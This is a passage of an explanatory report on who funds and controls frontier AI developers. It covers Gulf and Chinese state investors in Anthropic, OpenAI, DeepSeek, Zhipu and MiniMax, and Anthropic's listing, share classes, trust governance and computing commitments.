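### From Anthropic to Abu Dhabi's rulers

The people at the top of MGX are well known, but the percentages that connect them to Anthropic are not.

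1. **Anthropic to MGX.** MGX has disclosed its paper gain, but not how many shares it owns or which legal entities hold them. Anthropic's prospectus did not have to name it, because it owns less than 5 percent.
2. **MGX to its investors.** MGX manages other people's money as well as Abu Dhabi's. In 2026 it closed a $49 billion fund with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* (2026). They include pension funds and other state funds, reports 卜, in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. Their names, and their share of the Anthropic stake, are not public.
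3. **MGX to its founders.** Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 launched MGX in 2024. How they divide its ownership is not public.
4. **The founders to the state.** The government of Abu Dhabi owns Mubadala. G42 has private shareholders too, including Microsoft, and does not publish a full list.
5. **The state to the ruling family.** Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. He is Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, who rules Abu Dhabi.

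The heads of Mubadala and G42 also attend MGX's board meetings, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026). Outsiders can therefore tell who would decide whether to sell MGX's Anthropic shares, but not how much of the proceeds would go to the state.

Anthropic's listing may fill part of the disclosure gap. Large investment managers that deal in American shares must publish their US-listed holdings every quarter, and Mubadala already does. If Mubadala still holds Anthropic shares at the end of 2026, they should appear in its mid-February 2027 filing.

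### How a shock could travel through a state fund

Gulf governments have historically earned between 50 and almost 90 percent of their revenue from energy, according to Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital*. If oil income falls, a government may pay less into its fund or take money out. A war also adds costs. Patterson cites a mid-April estimate that repairing the region's energy infrastructure would cost more than $25 billion, and defence spending would add to that.

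A fund can also stop paying for political reasons, even when it has plenty of money. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* argues that Gulf money will slow or go elsewhere if governments decide that American partnerships make them a target. American sanctions could also cut off the money. When the United States sanctioned Russia's sovereign fund in 2022, American companies could no longer take its money, though no Gulf fund has faced similar sanctions.

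As with a bankrupt investor, the main danger is that the developer won't receive money it still expects, such as investment in its next funding round or a promised contribution to a data centre. A fund that needs cash could also sell its existing shares.

During the war, Gulf governments considered several of these steps. An official told Mills, Uppal and Maccioni that three of the region's four largest economies had begun reviewing their funds' strategies, and that the options included selling investments and going back on pledges. The Circuit's *Gulf governments review foreign investments amid Iran conflict* reports that officials also examined whether they could invoke force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from performing when events beyond its control prevent it.

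The direct threat to developers was smaller than the size of these funds suggests. The seven largest Gulf funds invested $119 billion in 2025 across all industries and countries. Between February and May 2026, investors promised OpenAI and Anthropic $217 billion. If MGX had withdrawn from OpenAI's round in March, OpenAI would have had to replace less than a tenth of the round.

Patterson is more worried about indirect exposure. Gulf funds also invest in data centres and through American managers such as Blackstone and BlackRock. If that money stopped, hyperscalers, whose shareholders were already uneasy about their debts, would have to borrow more. She sees no other state funds that are both large enough and willing to replace the Gulf's.

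### What the funds did

OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of its round on 27 February (Fitzgerald, 2026), one day before the war began. MGX joined the round later. OpenAI named it as a co-leader on 24 March, more than three weeks into the war, and completed the round a week later. MGX invested in Anthropic again in May and bought more shares at the listing in November.

Other Gulf funds also kept investing. The research firm Global SWF found that Abu Dhabi's three large funds and Saudi Arabia's PIF kept up their usual pace in the first three months of the war, according to The National (2026). Only QIA slowed down. It invested about $3.5 billion in that period, about $2 billion less than its usual quarterly amount, which is a cut of more than a third.

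| Invested after the war began, $ billion | Developed markets | Emerging markets |
|---|---|---|
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Over 5.6 | 0.3 |
| QIA (Qatar) | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| PIF (Saudi Arabia) | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| L'imad (Abu Dhabi) | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Geography probably explains much of the difference between Qatar and the others. Abu Dhabi can pipe some of its oil to a port outside the strait, and Saudi Arabia can send some to the Red Sea. Qatar has no such route for its gas, and a drone strike also forced it to suspend production at its main export plant. Semafor (2026) reported that in April the World Bank expected Qatar's economy to shrink by more than 5 percent in 2026.

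PIF kept investing, but mostly outside developed markets. Its governor announced in April that the fund would cut the international share of its investments from 30 to 20 percent. Patterson attributes this mainly to a strategy that began before the war. The cut could still mean less Saudi money for American developers.

These figures cover all industries, so they do not show whether QIA's cut affected AI, and they do not list MGX separately. Some of the deals may have been agreed before the war, and Global SWF qualified its finding that the funds had not slowed down with "(yet)". MGX's later purchases are stronger evidence of continued investment, because it could have skipped Anthropic's rounds without breaking any known commitment. But there would be no public trace if a fund quietly decided against an investment or asked for an extra month to pay.

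GIC also bought more Anthropic shares in 2026, although Singapore does not depend on oil exports. Expected returns therefore seem to have mattered more than oil income to both GIC and MGX.

MGX's new fund has made it less dependent on Abu Dhabi's budget, but has also given it outside investors who will want their money back. In October its board discussed selling some holdings to pay them early. MGX might therefore sell Anthropic or OpenAI shares to pay investors, even if Abu Dhabi is not short of money.

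### The IMF's warning

In April 2026 the IMF warned that AI investment "could slow significantly if the conflict persists", which would hurt companies that relied on circular financing. It was mainly concerned with global financial conditions. More expensive energy raises inflation, which pushes up interest rates and makes it harder to raise money. The IMF thought the effect on financial stability had been modest so far.

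The slowdown had not happened by the summer. AI companies had raised a record $416.6 billion in 2026, nearly twice as much as in all of 2025, NDTV reports. The IMF's warning depended on how long the war lasted, so this does not prove it wrong. Wartime energy prices may have contributed to the higher interest rates that hurt neoclouds later in the year, but that would be a shock common to all borrowers, not contagion from a sovereign fund.

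The war did more direct damage to computing in the Gulf. According to DW, Iran launched missiles and drones at American technology companies' offices and data centres in the UAE, and the blockade of the strait delayed hardware deliveries. OpenAI is exposed to both risks through the one-gigawatt cluster it is developing in Abu Dhabi with G42 and other partners. Losing the use of that site could hurt OpenAI more than losing MGX as an investor, because MGX has provided only a small part of its funding.

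### Amodei's memo

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected Gulf investors to gain some influence through their money. In 2024 Anthropic refused Saudi money on national security grounds, and Amodei wrote that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced. But in a July 2025 message to staff, he said Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

His main reason was competition. He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which rivals gained an advantage by getting closer to Gulf governments. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he also acknowledged the investment would enrich dictators, but thought a business could hardly run on the principle that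 no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

Amodei wanted the investments to be "purely financial", with no control over the company. But *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports his concern that an investor who might contribute to the next round has some "soft power" even without formal rights, and that the largest sums might not be available unless Anthropic agreed to other requests. QIA invested less than two months later.

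The memo is unusually direct evidence that a frontier developer changed its policy on who could own it because it needed money. It does not show that any investor has since changed how Anthropic tests or releases its models.

Critics think the change of policy undermines Anthropic's public position. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) points to a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic urged democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, especially China's, without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. The omission is fair to criticise. But a stake of 1 or 2 percent is far from a controlling one, and the policy paper shows that Anthropic was still willing to attack an authoritarian government in public, though not one that had invested in the company.

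The funds give commercial reasons for investing. MGX expects the three developers it backs to succeed in different markets: OpenAI with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX talks AI investment strategy, deal access*. MGX has also publicly praised Anthropic's safety research. According to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*, GIC says Anthropic's emphasis on responsible development strengthened its confidence in the company.

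GIC has also helped Anthropic with data centres, foreign expansion and introductions to business leaders. Such help can create the soft power that Amodei described, because a developer may come to rely on it and would lose it in a quarrel with the investor. Singapore gets less criticism than Abu Dhabi for this, probably because people worry less about what its government might ask for.

### Votes, information and foreign-investment review

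State funds have little formal power at any of the three developers. The founders and an independent trust control Anthropic, a foundation controls OpenAI, and Musk controls SpaceX. No state fund is known to have a seat on Anthropic's board.

Less is known about what the funds are allowed to see, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its agreements with them. Large investors in private companies often negotiate for regular accounts and briefings. Sharing financial reports with the funds would be fairly harmless, but sharing details of a model's security or training would not. Since its listing, Anthropic has had to publish its accounts every quarter, so its shareholders have less need for private financial briefings.

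The US government can check some of these arrangements. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury, can impose conditions on a foreign investment, and the president can block it. The committee can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, infrastructure or personal data, if the investor gets any of these rights:

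- a seat on the board, or the right to attend its meetings as an observer
- access to important technical information that is not public
- a say in decisions about the sensitive technology or data

A state-controlled investor generally has to notify CFIUS before buying at least 25 percent of the votes in such a company. The committee normally cannot review a stake of 1 or 2 percent that carries none of the listed rights. The "purely financial" terms that Amodei wanted would therefore limit a fund's influence and let the deal avoid review. Skipping the review is reasonable as far as formal rights go, but it means nobody in government has to consider the soft power that worried him.

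According to press reports in 2023, CFIUS made a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed. The law keeps CFIUS filings confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the committee has reviewed a stake such as MGX's or set any conditions on it.

### Investment in exchange for chips

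Gulf states want American AI chips as well as returns on their investments, and since 2023 they have needed US export licences to buy the most advanced chips. In May 2025 the US and the UAE announced an agreement to build a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's leading chips.

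This exchange may help explain why MGX kept investing through the war. The fund plans to put up to 80 percent of its portfolio into American projects, and cutting back could have weakened Abu Dhabi's case for more chips. The exchange also creates a risk unrelated to oil, because Abu Dhabi would have less reason to keep funding American AI if Washington stopped granting licences.

The United States gains influence over its investors in the same way. In early 2024, while seeking closer ties with American technology companies, G42 said it had sold its investments in China.

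OpenAI depends on Abu Dhabi more extensively than other developers do. MGX owns some of its shares and G42 is helping to build its cluster there, so OpenAI could lose both an investor and a site in a dispute with Sheikh Tahnoon. Anthropic's difficulty is more political. In 2025 it defended strict limits on chip exports, which companies such as Nvidia opposed, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). If Anthropic opposed an export licence for G42 today, it would be opposing a company whose chairman also chairs one of Anthropic's largest institutional shareholders.

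## Hedge-fund and state money behind Chinese developers

The Chinese government both regulates its country's developers and invests in some of them, whereas Gulf governments own small stakes in developers that another country regulates. The Chinese state invested late in DeepSeek, which relied on the fortune of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, until June 2026. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, took money from several Chinese cities before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax, which listed there a day later, had relied more on technology companies for funding.

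### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer, in 2015. The fund announced an AI research lab in April 2023 and spun it off as DeepSeek that July. Many news reports call High-Flyer DeepSeek's owner, including Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026), but China's company register shows a looser link. *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* (DigiTimes) reports that Liang raised his direct stake from 1 to 34 percent in April 2026. *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (ciw.news) reports that a partnership he controls held the other 66 percent. The two firms therefore share a controlling owner, and neither is the other's parent. Major decisions at a Chinese company need two-thirds of the votes, so 34 percent would give Liang a veto even without the partnership.

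If High-Flyer failed, its creditors would probably have no claim on DeepSeek's shares, though they could claim any chips that High-Flyer owned and DeepSeek used. A bad trading year was the likelier danger, because it would cut High-Flyer's fees. For example, a hedge fund with 50 billion yuan might charge 1 percent of assets plus 20 percent of any profit. It would collect 4.5 billion yuan in fees if it earned 40 percent in a year, but only 0.5 billion if it earned nothing. After a losing year, a fund usually can't charge the profit fee again until its clients have recovered their losses.

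High-Flyer's results have varied a lot. It apologised to clients for heavy losses in late 2021 and earned about 57 percent on average in 2025, according to press reports at the time. The share of its fee income that went to DeepSeek is not public. The Information reports that DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million in the first seven months of 2026. At that rate, it would lose about 1.2 billion yuan a year, which the fund in the example could cover easily in its good year but not in its flat one.

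There is no sign that a trading loss forced DeepSeek to seek outside money. Fortune wrote in July that High-Flyer could pay for years of research. In ciw.news's view, Liang wanted a market price for DeepSeek's shares so he could offer staff valuable options and keep rivals from hiring them away. The Information attributes the decision to raise money to alarm at Anthropic's Mythos model. Both explanations involve competition, and both could be true.

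### Investors without votes

DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan ($23 billion) in two rounds. The amounts below come from *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), and the state's share of each round comes from *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (东方财富网, 2026).

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Liang himself | About 20 billion | Not reported |
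| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| State investors' share | 2 percent | 27 percent |
| Who got votes | Only the national AI fund | No outside investor |

Nearly all the investors bought into partnerships that Liang manages, and the partnerships own the DeepSeek shares. First-round investors also agreed not to sell for five years, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. A company 99 percent owned by Liang runs the second-round partnership. The company's registered contribution appears to be about 5,000 yuan ($750), yet it controls a 17.3 percent stake in DeepSeek worth about 106 billion yuan.

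*DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that some investors asked for better terms but learned that almost nothing was negotiable, and that they received little information about DeepSeek. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to join such a structure.

By a rough calculation, state investors now own about 5 percent of DeepSeek. The national AI fund, the only one of them with voting rights, paid about 980 million yuan for a stake that is now about 0.25 percent. ciw.news concludes that anyone doing business with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with Liang and Beijing. That may be right, but Liang can outvote the fund on everything, so the government's power comes from regulation rather than the fund's shares. For example, a Chinese company has to register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public.

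### What outsiders can trace

China's company register revealed more about DeepSeek's investors than American filings reveal about an SPV that holds Anthropic shares. It listed all 31 new partners in the second-round vehicle and their percentage stakes. But Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) notes that the register does not give the size of the round, so that figure still comes from press reports.

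Some of the partners are funds with many investors. One fund run by Monolith Capital invested about 7.5 billion yuan, and 杨 traced part of its money to 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili, the tea-shop chain Mixue and Zijin Mining. Anyone who buys Mixue shares therefore also buys a tiny indirect interest in DeepSeek. Another listed company, Jiuan Medical, paid 750 million yuan through a different fund for a stake of about 0.21 percent. According to a Reuters story carried by WDEZ, the companies did not specify in their filings what kind of securities they bought.

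DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, which would require it to publish audited accounts. It has hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing. An arm of CITIC Securities also put up 7.7 percent of the second-round vehicle's money, so the firm stands to gain if the shares sell at a high price.

### Zhipu's and MiniMax's accounts

Zhipu, then formally named Knowledge Atlas Technology, lost 4.72 billion yuan (about $670 million) in 2025 on revenue of 724 million yuan, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. It ended the year with 2.26 billion yuan of cash. Its liabilities exceeded its assets by 8.1 billion yuan because it had sold 10.07 billion yuan worth of shares that investors could require it to buy back. Without those rights, its assets would have exceeded its liabilities by about 2 billion yuan.

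Zhipu's listing was far more urgent than its cash balance suggests because investors had the right to make the company buy back their shares. The amount it might have to repay grew by 937 million yuan during 2025, not counting new investments, much as a loan builds up interest. Zhipu had enough cash to pay less than a quarter of what investors could have demanded. The listing on 8 January 2026 turned their claims into ordinary shares and raised about 4.5 billion yuan.

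In the first half of 2026, Zhipu lost another 2.07 billion yuan while its revenue grew fivefold to 954 million yuan, according to Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. At that rate, its cash at the start of the year plus the money from the listing would last just over a year and a half. Zhipu also had 5.2 billion yuan of unused bank credit at the end of 2025, and it plans to raise 15 billion yuan in a second listing in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

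Zhipu's shareholders before the listing included the delivery company Meituan, with about 4.3 percent, and Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. Zhipu had raised over 8.3 billion yuan in eight rounds, partly from state-owned investors, according to a summary on Webull. Press reports in 2025 described investments by state companies in Hangzhou (at least 1 billion yuan), Shanghai (1 billion), Zhuhai (500 million) and Chengdu (300 million). These investments make up about a third of the money raised, but the four cities' combined stake must be smaller than a third because they invested late, at higher prices. State funds in Beijing, Zhipu's home city, had also invested.

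MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and had roughly $1 billion in cash and similar assets, according to press reports on its prospectus. Most of the loss, like Anthropic's, was an accounting effect of the company's rising valuation. Alibaba was its largest known outside shareholder in December 2025, with 13.66 percent of the shares but only 3.64 percent of the votes, according to iTiger's *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*. iTiger lists companies such as Tencent, Xiaomi and the games maker miHoYo as strategic investors, but no city fund, though the list may be incomplete.

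MiniMax raised about $2 billion in July 2026, according to its shareholder circular, *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Of this, HK$6.5 billion ($830 million) came from interest-free convertible bonds due in 2027. If the share price stays too low for investors to convert, MiniMax will have to repay the bonds in cash or find new lenders within about a year of issuing them.

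### How a guidance fund works

A government guidance fund uses public money to attract private money into industries that officials want to develop. A national, provincial or city government puts in part of the capital, and a professional manager raises the rest from companies, banks and other state bodies. The fund then buys shares in start-ups. Fortune reports that state-backed investors anchor some of China's biggest AI funding rounds and that private investors join them.

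Two kinds of terms can matter to a developer:

- **Local investment.** Suppose a city puts 2 billion yuan into a fund and requires 1.5 times that sum to go to local businesses. The manager must then invest 3 billion yuan in companies that are in the city or agree to move there, open an office or build a data centre.
- **Buy-back.** The company, and sometimes its founder personally, promises to repurchase the fund's shares if it has not listed by a certain date. On a 500 million yuan investment with 8 percent simple interest, the company would owe 700 million after five years.

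Private investors in China commonly ask for buy-back rights too. In a boom, the developer lists on the stock market and the rights lapse, so it pays nothing. In a slump, the market may be closed to new companies, and several investors can demand repayment at once. Press reports in 2024 described state-backed funds suing dozens of founders over buy-back promises. Officials who lose public money may face an investigation, so they can have more reason than private investors to insist on repayment.

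In January 2025 China's cabinet told governments not to set up state investment funds to lure companies from elsewhere, and encouraged them to reduce or drop local-investment requirements. It also told them to tolerate losses on individual investments. These rules should make the funds more patient investors, but they do not cancel terms companies had already signed.

### Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba and Tencent both own shares in several developers whose models compete with their own. The Zhipu and Moonshot entries below come from press reports and Alibaba's disclosures in 2023 and 2024, and later share sales will have reduced those stakes.

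| Developer | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Discussed investing, but is not among the named investors | 20 billion yuan for about 4 percent, without votes |
| MiniMax | 13.66 percent before the listing; also bought shares in the listing | Investor |
| Zhipu | Investor since 2023 | Investor since 2023 |
| Moonshot | About 36 percent in early 2024 | Investor since 2024 |

Alibaba is MiniMax's shareholder, supplier, customer and competitor, an arrangement similar to Google's and Amazon's with Anthropic. Hong Kong's rules make the two companies' dealings easier to see, because a listed company must publish an annual limit for large regular transactions with a major shareholder and get its other shareholders to approve it. Alibaba paid MiniMax about $500,000 for access to its models in the first half of 2026. In August MiniMax proposed raising the 2026 limit on these payments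 from $650,000 to $7.5 million, and to $33 million by 2028. Even the highest figure is small beside the sums MiniMax is raising, so Alibaba's purchases are not propping up its investment. MiniMax also buys cloud services from Alibaba under a separate agreement with its own limits.

Either Tencent or Alibaba could absorb the failure of one developer. Tencent's 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek is about a tenth of its profit for 2024. A political problem could do more damage because it could affect several developers at once. Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing in November 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. If they acted against Alibaba again and it stopped investing, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu could all lose a source of money, and their cloud supply might also be at risk.

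### Can state backing prevent a failure?

Zhipu is the best evidence that state money can soften a shock. In January 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, which bars American companies from selling it controlled technology without a licence. New American rules also stopped US investors from funding the most powerful Chinese models. Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu that March, and Shanghai in July. The timing suggests the cities were willing to replace foreign money, although they were also competing for AI companies and might have invested anyway.

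DeepSeek's second round is weaker evidence, despite the jump in the state's share. Investors wanted more shares than they could get, so the state was not rescuing the company. DeepSeek also did not need the cash, since it could accept a delay. The only known interruption came in July, when Liang suspended the round, partly out of frustration that remarks he had reportedly made to investors about China's dependence on Nvidia chips were being reported online, according to Fan and Li. The round had resumed by early August (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*) and raised twice its 50 billion yuan target.

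State backing may also protect a company without protecting its lenders. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group controlled by a state university, defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond in November 2020. Its factories kept running and new owners took over, but many creditors had to wait years or accept shares instead of cash. If a Chinese developer got into financial trouble, its models and staff might similarly move to a government-approved owner while its lenders waited for repayment or took shares.

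Local governments could cause trouble for the AI developers they back if their own finances weaken further. Many depended on selling land to property developers, and that income fell sharply after 2021. In November 2024 Beijing approved a 10 trillion yuan programme to refinance their hidden debts. A city short of money could miss an instalment it had promised to a fund, refuse to join the next round or enforce its buy-back rights. Zhipu is now less exposed to this risk because it has listed, and so is DeepSeek, because its state investors are mostly large national companies such as China Mobile.

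American sanctions now threaten Chinese developers' access to computing power more than their funding. Zhipu has responded by running its models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and DeepSeek reportedly plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 Huawei chips. Both companies therefore depend on a few domestic manufacturers, which the state also supports.

### Evidence on safety decisions

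In May 2026, The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* suggested that a state-backed lead investor might question DeepSeek's practice of publishing its model weights. So far there is no sign of this. The national AI fund invested in June, and DeepSeek released the weights of several new models between July and October. Liang had also told investors that he would keep publishing weights and would put research ahead of quick profits. The investors have no votes, so they also could not make him hold back a dangerous model.

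Zhipu has published more about its precautions. Its *Interim Results Announcement* reports that outside security teams tested its models before it released the weights, and that only verified researchers can use the most sensitive hacking abilities. Losses of more than 300 million yuan a month at the time did not stop it from taking these steps. But this account of the precautions is the company's own, and in its business review Zhipu does not disclose how much it spends on safety or whether a test has ever delayed a release. It also presents safety as good business, because customers want outside confirmation before they rely on a model.

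Zhipu's results and press accounts of DeepSeek's two funding rounds contain nothing linking an investor's demand to a decision about testing, pausing or safety staff. This is only weak evidence that no such demand exists, because the investment agreements are private and an official could influence a release without owning shares.

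## Anthropic's listing: who controls the company and what it has promised to pay

Anthropic's listing in New York on 19 November 2026 shows how much a private developer has to reveal when it goes public, as DeepSeek plans to do in Shanghai. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus published on 26 October, and its November amendments explain who votes, what the company owes and when much of it is due.

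Some of the disclosures could have come only from Anthropic. For example, Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $2 billion, which Anthropic could lose by enforcing those terms. These customers probably include other developers that trained models on answers from Anthropic's model, Claude.

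### Who owns the shares

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.7 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable. At the listing price of $83 a share, the stakes were worth about $159 billion and $147 billion. These percentages count only existing shares. Including the shares Anthropic has promised to staff and others, Amazon's stake would be nearly 11 percent and Google's nearly 10. That may be how Amazon's stake fits under the 12 percent cap reported in Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

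The seven co-founders together own roughly 13 percent of Anthropic, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which include some stock options. Investors who bought in the public offering got about 7.5 percent.

Anthropic sold $79.4 billion of new shares in the offering, and the co-founders sold about $2 billion of their own, about $280 million each. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of new shares at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, AMD bought $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron bought $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $500 million. Anthropic expected to keep $104.8 billion from its two sales of new shares after fees and expenses, Observer reports.

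All seven companies sell chips, memory or cloud services that Anthropic's computing depends on, so the placement is partly circular financing. Google's and AMD's purchases count towards investments they had already promised, so only the $13.5 billion from the other five is new investment.

The amended prospectus also gives more detail on the conditions of suppliers' funding. Google and AMD tie part of their funding to Anthropic's lease obligations or to bringing their equipment into use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing capacity targets. These terms reward Anthropic for expanding, so if it slowed its expansion for safety reasons, it could receive less money from suppliers as well as from customers.

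### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separates votes from profits by issuing five kinds of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes on ordinary matters | Power over the board | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | One per share, 49.9% in total | A minority say on three of seven directors | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | None | Yes |
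| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1%, from a single share | A majority say on three of seven directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None in ordinary elections | No |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their task is to help the company balance profit against its stated purpose. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Other trustees include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but none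 of these four is known mainly for it. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

### Who can overrule whom

On ordinary matters, four founders can outvote everyone else. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a simple majority settles most questions, so Dario Amodei cannot decide alone. If the founders can't form a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic: Who controls the votes*. Public shareholders could therefore settle a question on which the founders were deadlocked, but the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) is nearly right to argue that they can do nothing if management fails.

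Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If the directors of a listed company fail to do this, Delaware law also lets anyone with $2 million of its shares sue. The directors will usually win if they informed themselves and had no personal stake in the decision.

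A shareholder in financial trouble could not pass control of Anthropic to its creditors. Class N shares normally turn into voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. If Amazon had to sell its whole stake, the buyers would get votes, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1 percent of the vote. Its voting weight also adjusts when Anthropic issues new stock, so the founders can keep raising money without losing control.

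The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it chooses four of the seven directors, and a board can normally replace a chief executive by majority vote. The founders' shareholding gives them no say over those four seats.

The founders can get rid of the trust, however, if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders back them, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, warns that the founders and employees could do this together during a fight over whether to delay a model. thezvi agrees that the two groups together can overrule the trust, and adds that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

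The trust's original design had a different check. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a rule that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders check the trustees, with a threshold that would rise over time. Under the new rule, outside investors cannot abolish the trust however many shares they buy, and a single founder can save it. This leaves the trust more exposed to the people it is meant to oversee than to outside investors.

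Legal power may not be enough in a dispute. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him four days later, after employees revolted and investors objected. Anthropic's 5,300 employees own an estimated $232 billion of its equity, and many of them would lose a lot of money if the trust's directors stopped a release and the shares fell.

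Each founder owns more than $20 billion of stock but can sell or give away 98 percent of it while keeping a vote on the Class F share. A founder who had sold that much would lose little if the share price fell, whether because of a delay or because the company did badly for other reasons.

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' share without paying for it. Class A holders would then elect three directors, while the trust would still choose four. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors would also then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

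### A $104 billion loss that used little cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of it ($94.3 billion) came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, as in the first half of the year. For example, if an investor lends $10 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and the share price triples, Anthropic owes shares worth $30 billion and records a $20 billion loss, although it has paid nothing. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because the new shares reduce their percentage of the company.

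The operating loss, which measures the business itself, was $1.3 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of about $1 billion in the second quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). It then lost $567 million in the third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO*. The remaining $8 billion or so of the net loss probably came from other financing charges.

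Anthropic's cash is a better guide to its health. By the end of June it had used up less than $10 billion of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised, and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. thezvi considers the company profitable for the purposes that matter most. That is fair for the first half of 2026, when its cash flow was positive, but those months are weak evidence about 2028, when much larger computing bills will be due.

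### The $900.9 billion of commitments

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and about half of the total is due by the end of 2030. Payments therefore have to rise to an average of about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, nearly three times the rate at which Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

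The table shows the largest contracts. The amounts come from different versions of the prospectus, reported by the Los Angeles Times, thezvi and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, so they don't add up to the total.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
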